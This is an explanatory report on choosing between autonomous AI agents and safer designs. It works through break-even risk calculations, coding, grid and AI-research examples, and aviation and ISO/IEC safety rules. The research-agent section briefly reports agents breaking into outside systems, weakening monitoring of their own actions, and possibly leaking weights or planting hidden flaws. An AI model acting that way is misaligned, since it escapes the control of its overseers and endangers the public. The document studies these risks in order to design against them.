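
Still, the belief is sometimes correct, and one company's restraint won't stop a rival that has already decided to go ahead. ARIA changed course partly because general AI had advanced faster than its plan for gatekeepers allowed. A developer can reduce the problem by offering to wait as long as its rivals do, but this works only if each company can check what the others are doing.

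Many operators have no rival that would deploy a riskier agent if they held back. For example, if a power company keeps an agent away from its grid controls, no competitor will install a riskier one there.

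## When a reliability requirement should change the design

An operator under no competitive pressure can choose between an agent and its alternatives on their merits. It needs answers to five questions:

1. What rate of catastrophic failure is tolerable, given the exposure?
2. What rate can the evidence support, counting both test results and the way the system is built?
3. Can someone detect the harm and undo it before it becomes permanent?
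4. Can engineers specify the unsafe outcomes precisely enough for a program to block them?
5. How much of the benefit depends on the system choosing its own actions?

If the evidence supports the required rate, the operator can use a general agent and stop there. If the evidence falls short, the choice depends on whether the harm is reversible and whether anyone can specify it:

| | Engineers can specify the harm | Nobody can specify the harm |
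|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo it in time | General agent with backups and simple limits | General agent with backups, delays and human review |
| Nobody can undo it in time | Capable system inside verified limits, a gatekeeper or a scaffold | Narrow tool, non-agentic predictor or no AI |

Making the harm reversible is worth trying first, because it leaves the agent most of its freedom. If an agent makes a ruinous payment once in 10,000 uses, and staff catch 99% of these payments during a 24-hour hold, one permanent loss remains per million uses. The hold lowers the catastrophic failure rate a hundredfold without any improvement to the agent, provided the agent cannot release the payments itself.

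When nobody can undo or specify a harm, the operator has to remove the system's ability to cause it. That usually means giving up the system's autonomy, so the operator needs to know how valuable that autonomy is.

### The break-even calculation

Let B be the extra benefit an agent brings each year compared with a safer design, and let L be the loss from a catastrophe. If the safer design lowers the yearly probability of that catastrophe by Δp, it is the better choice when:

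Δp × L > B

If the less safe design brings an extra benefit of $2 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the break-even Δp is 0.0002. The safer design is therefore worth choosing if it lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by more than 2 in 10,000, or prevents more than one catastrophe every 5,000 years on average.

The safer design has risks too, so what matters is how much lower its risk is than the agent's. If the agent's risk is 5 in 10,000 a year and the safer design's is 1 in 10,000, the reduction is worth $4 billion a year and the operator should choose the safer design. If the agent's risk is only 2.5 in 10,000, the reduction is worth $1.5 billion a year and the agent is the better choice.

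B also depends on which alternative the operator compares the agent with. An agent might earn $2 billion a year more than a tool that only gives advice, but $600 million more than a scaffold that automates most of the same work. If the scaffold is the alternative, the break-even reduction falls to 6 in 100,000. An operator who considers only the weakest alternative will overestimate the cost of safety.

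### When only an upper bound is available

The calculation requires a probability, but testing often gives only an upper bound. By the 3/T rule, three years of full-scale use without a catastrophe show only that the rate is below about one a year, which is 5,000 times the break-even rate of 2 in 10,000 a year. It would take 15,000 years of such use to show that the agent's rate is below break-even.

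An upper bound on the agent's risk can show that the agent is the better choice, but not that a safer design is. If the operator can be sure that the agent's risk is below the break-even figure, no safer design can reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost. If the bound is above that figure, the true risk could still be above or below it.

Treating the bound as an estimate leads to absurd results. At one catastrophe a year, the expected loss would be $10 trillion a year, which would rule out nearly any system, including a safer design with the same three-year record. It would be no better to assume that the risk is zero because nothing has gone wrong yet.

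A more useful method is to state how much doubt remains about the agent. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the agent's risk is negligible but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is dangerous, with a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe each year. The average risk is then 10 in 10,000 a year, five times the break-even figure. Three years without a catastrophe would lower the chance that the agent is dangerous only to about 0.74%, because even a dangerous agent would probably go that long without causing one. It would take about 16 years to lower that chance to 0.2%, the level at which the agent breaks even, and the public would bear the risk throughout.

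Evidence that can distinguish a dangerous agent from a safe one before release, or a design that limits what a dangerous agent could do, is therefore far more useful than a few more years without an incident.

### Expected value against precaution

The break-even test treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a smaller, certain loss. Advocates of precaution reject this when the loss is irreversible. They argue that anyone who wants to run a risky system must first show that its risk is acceptably low, however good the average outcome looks.

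The two approaches differ most clearly when many operators take the same risk. Suppose each of a hundred companies runs agents that add 1.9 in 10,000 a year to the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Each company passes the test, because it gains $2 billion a year and adds $1.9 billion of expected loss. Yet the chance that their agents cause at least one extra catastrophe within a century is about 85%.

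In expected-value terms, the companies' gain of $20 trillion over the century outweighs the expected loss of $19 trillion. That is a fair argument for accepting the risk if society can absorb the loss and rebuild, but not if the catastrophe would end the society that was supposed to enjoy the gains. The argument also offers little to people who bear the risk without sharing in the profit.

Refusing to deploy an agent as a precaution can also lead to disaster, for example if tired human operators cause a blackout that the agent would have prevented. A rule against every risk that nobody can bound would therefore forbid both deploying the agent and not deploying it. A strict precautionary rule also makes no distinction between an agent that would save a million lives and one that would save a company a million dollars.

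The strongest practical argument for precaution is that the probabilities are easy to manipulate. In the example above, an assessor with 1% doubt rejects the agent and one with 0.1% doubt accepts it, and no test could show which of them is right. The developer often supplies the figure and profits from a lower one. Putting the burden of proof on the developer at least gives it a reason to look for better evidence.

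Waiting can have a higher expected value than running the agent now, even when the agent already passes the break-even test. If there is a 0.1% chance that the agent is dangerous, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and running it for ten years brings an expected net gain of about $10 billion. If a year of research could reveal for certain whether the agent was dangerous, the operator could wait, then run it for nine years only if it was safe. That plan is worth about $18 billion, but waiting is the better choice only if the research would settle the question.

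Expected value works well when society could recover from the loss and the probability comes from measurement. When society could not recover and the probability is mostly opinion, a fixed ceiling on risk is safer, and operators can still use expected value to choose among designs that stay below it. Aviation already works roughly this way, since an airline's profits do not entitle it to a higher rate of catastrophic failure.

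### Three uses of AI

One general model could write software, run an electricity grid and do AI research. The answers to the five questions differ between these jobs because the model can reach different things in each. The rates and sums of money in these examples are invented.

| | Coding agent | Grid controller | AI research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable failure rate | Many failed changes per 100 | One wide blackout per 10,000 years | At most 2 catastrophes per 10,000 years |
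| Evidence for that rate | Ordinary testing is enough | Testing is not enough, but physics and proofs help | Far too little |
| Can someone undo the harm in time? | Yes, until release | Seldom | Often not |
| Can engineers specify the harm? | Simple access limits are enough | Mostly | Only in part |
| Benefit that needs autonomy | Most of it | Fast control, but not broad goals | Much of it |
| Best design | General agent on a separate copy | Optimiser inside verified limits | Agent with divided permissions |

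The coding agent works on a copy of a program, and nothing it writes reaches users until it passes tests and a programmer approves it. If a good change saves $200 and a bad one costs $100 to find and undo, the agent pays for itself unless more than two-thirds of its changes are bad.

Access to the live system would change that calculation. If one change in 100,000 destroyed a database worth $5 million, the expected loss would be $50 per change. A backup that the agent cannot reach might limit the damage to $20,000, lowering the expected loss to 20 cents. The company therefore has a very good reason to take away the agent's access to the database and the backups, but no reason to replace the agent with a narrow tool. The company should also keep control of releases, because once a faulty update like CrowdStrike's has reached users, reverting the change in its own files does not undo the harm.

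The grid controller's tolerated rate of one wide blackout per 10,000 years is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. To demonstrate that rate by running the controller, operators would need 30,000 years without a failure. Suppose a general agent with direct control of the switches would save $50 million a year more than a guarded optimiser, and a wide blackout would cost $50 billion. The guarded optimiser would then break even if it prevented an average of one wide blackout per 1,000 years. That is ten times the tolerated rate, but operators would still need 3,000 failure-free years to show that the agent's blackout rate was no higher.

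Engineers can specify most of what must not happen on a grid as limits on line flows, voltages and frequency. The operator can therefore use a gatekeeper to check an optimiser's actions against those limits and keep most of the savings. A general agent could still read weather reports and draft maintenance schedules, as long as it has no way to operate the switches.

This design needs more than existing agent software provides. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed agents for power systems, robots and vehicles, high-performance computing, and communication networks. In all four fields, it found too little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring, and no safety guarantees that both account for the field's own rules and hold up under unfamiliar conditions or attack.

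The AI research agent is the hardest case. With broad permissions, it can change code, start training runs, read a model's weights and use the internet. It could leak the weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them, or pass a hidden flaw to the next model. If a company runs 10,000 copies around the clock, a limit of 2 catastrophes per 10,000 years is about 2 × 10⁻¹² catastrophes per agent-hour.

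The available evidence falls far short of that standard. Agents have already broken into outside systems during tests and weakened the monitoring of their own actions. Some harms are easy to specify, such as sending weights outside the company, but nobody can write a program that checks whether a training run will produce a model with harmful aims.

Autonomy is also worth a great deal here, because requiring a person to approve every step would slow the research to human speed. The developer can keep much of that value by letting the agent run experiments freely on small models in an isolated network with a fixed computing budget. People would control access to the most powerful models' weights, the internet, large training runs and the monitoring software. If these restrictions cost $600 million a year out of a $2 billion benefit, they would need to lower the annual probability of a $10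 trillion loss by at least 6 in 100,000 to be worthwhile. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that broad permissions add less than this much risk.

Even with divided permissions, the agent's results may contain an error or a deliberate flaw that people then build into a larger model. The developer has to check that model separately, and the same agent should not be the only checker.

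### When to combine designs or use no AI

A mixture of designs makes sense when failures in some parts of a job would be worse than in others. The grid needs strict limits on its switches but not on its maintenance schedule, so applying the strictest design to everything would waste most of an agent's value. But the parts must be separate in practice, so an agent that plans the power flows must not be able to edit the program that enforces the limits.

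Using no AI is best when the harm is permanent, nobody can specify that harm, and the benefit is small. An automatic system for ordering a nuclear strike would save a few minutes, but a single false alarm could start a war. Advice from a narrow tool might not be much safer, because an officer with five minutes to decide could not check it. AI is also unnecessary when a conventional program works just as well, as it does for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

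The comparison has to include the risks of the existing system. If a grid's human operators and old software would cause a wide blackout once in 1,000 years, and a guarded AI controller would cause one in 5,000 years, then the annual risk of a wide blackout is 8 in 10,000 higher without the AI controller. Under the break-even test, refusing the AI would make sense only if the benefits of refusing outweighed this extra risk.

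### Aviation's limits on machine learning

Aviation regulators already limit designs according to how severe the effects of a failure could be. They assign each piece of software or hardware an assurance level, from A, if its failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, if its failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence.

In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it will initially accept only AI components that contain no items at level A or B, the top two levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. Similar limits apply in air traffic control. EASA explains that it has little operating experience with its guidance and that developers still lack accepted ways to meet some of the most demanding objectives.

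Ordinary evidence about software does not fill this gap. For critical software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests exercise. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. They add that developers cannot claim a lower level for a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system.

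EASA grades autonomy separately from severity. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all. So an AI system that only gives advice can still be too critical to approve if a pilot who followed bad advice could lose the aircraft.

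The guidance is not law, but EASA can apply it to individual projects. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition based on its rules for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to meet the objectives in the first version of the guidance. In November 2025 the agency proposed general rules on trustworthy AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, these would also initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and would forbid safety-related systems from learning during operation. A second proposal is meant to connect the general rules to existing aviation law.

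EASA (2026) then released a draft update of the guidance in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) still described both the rules and the update as proposals.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA considers artificial general intelligence impossible to certify at present. Language models could qualify under strict limits on how critical their function is. The draft would also give some weight to expected benefits by letting an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer drop one assurance level but, as a precaution, never where its failure could be catastrophic.

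Pilots want a tighter limit on autonomy. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. The US FAA has started with individual applications instead of general guidance, but it is similarly cautious about how severe the effects of a failure could be. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes. The developers chose it as a level D trial because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

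### ISO/IEC classes for industrial safety functions

Industrial engineers can consult ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024 that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology used in safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Class II or III.

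What a designer may do with Class III technology depends on its role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Position on Class III technology |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety function, where it can make automatic decisions | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | In the safety function, without automatic decisions, such as diagnostics | No adequate methods known |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety function | No adequate methods known |
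| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No adequate methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing standards apply |

Even at A1, the report allows for Class I and Class II technology, so it has no blanket ban like EASA's initial limit on levels A and B. It notes, however, that some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions.

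The difference between levels C and D matters for the grid controller. If the gatekeeper blocks every unsafe plan, the optimiser may qualify for level D. But the report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and an optimiser that keeps pushing the grid towards its limits does this. The designer would have to show that the gatekeeper can block unsafe plans however many the optimiser proposes, or use an optimiser that engineers know how to assure.

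The report covers AI in protective functions. It puts making the underlying design inherently safer first but offers no method for doing so, so an engineer who uses the report has already decided what kind of system to protect. Neither the report nor EASA's guidance includes a calculation of how much benefit autonomy would bring.

In August 2026, the British standards catalogue still listed ISO/IEC's 2024 report, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, as current. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the report's descriptions into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, says the first part will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI systems, and AI used to develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains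 worked examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

These rules can accommodate a coding agent even when it helps build a critical system. According to EASA's conference paper, a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An AI research agent falls outside both schemes because it neither flies an aircraft nor forms part of an industrial safety function. Al-Refai and colleagues want a common framework for agents, with graded certification like aviation's. Whoever writes that framework would first have to decide which of a research agent's permissions count as level A.
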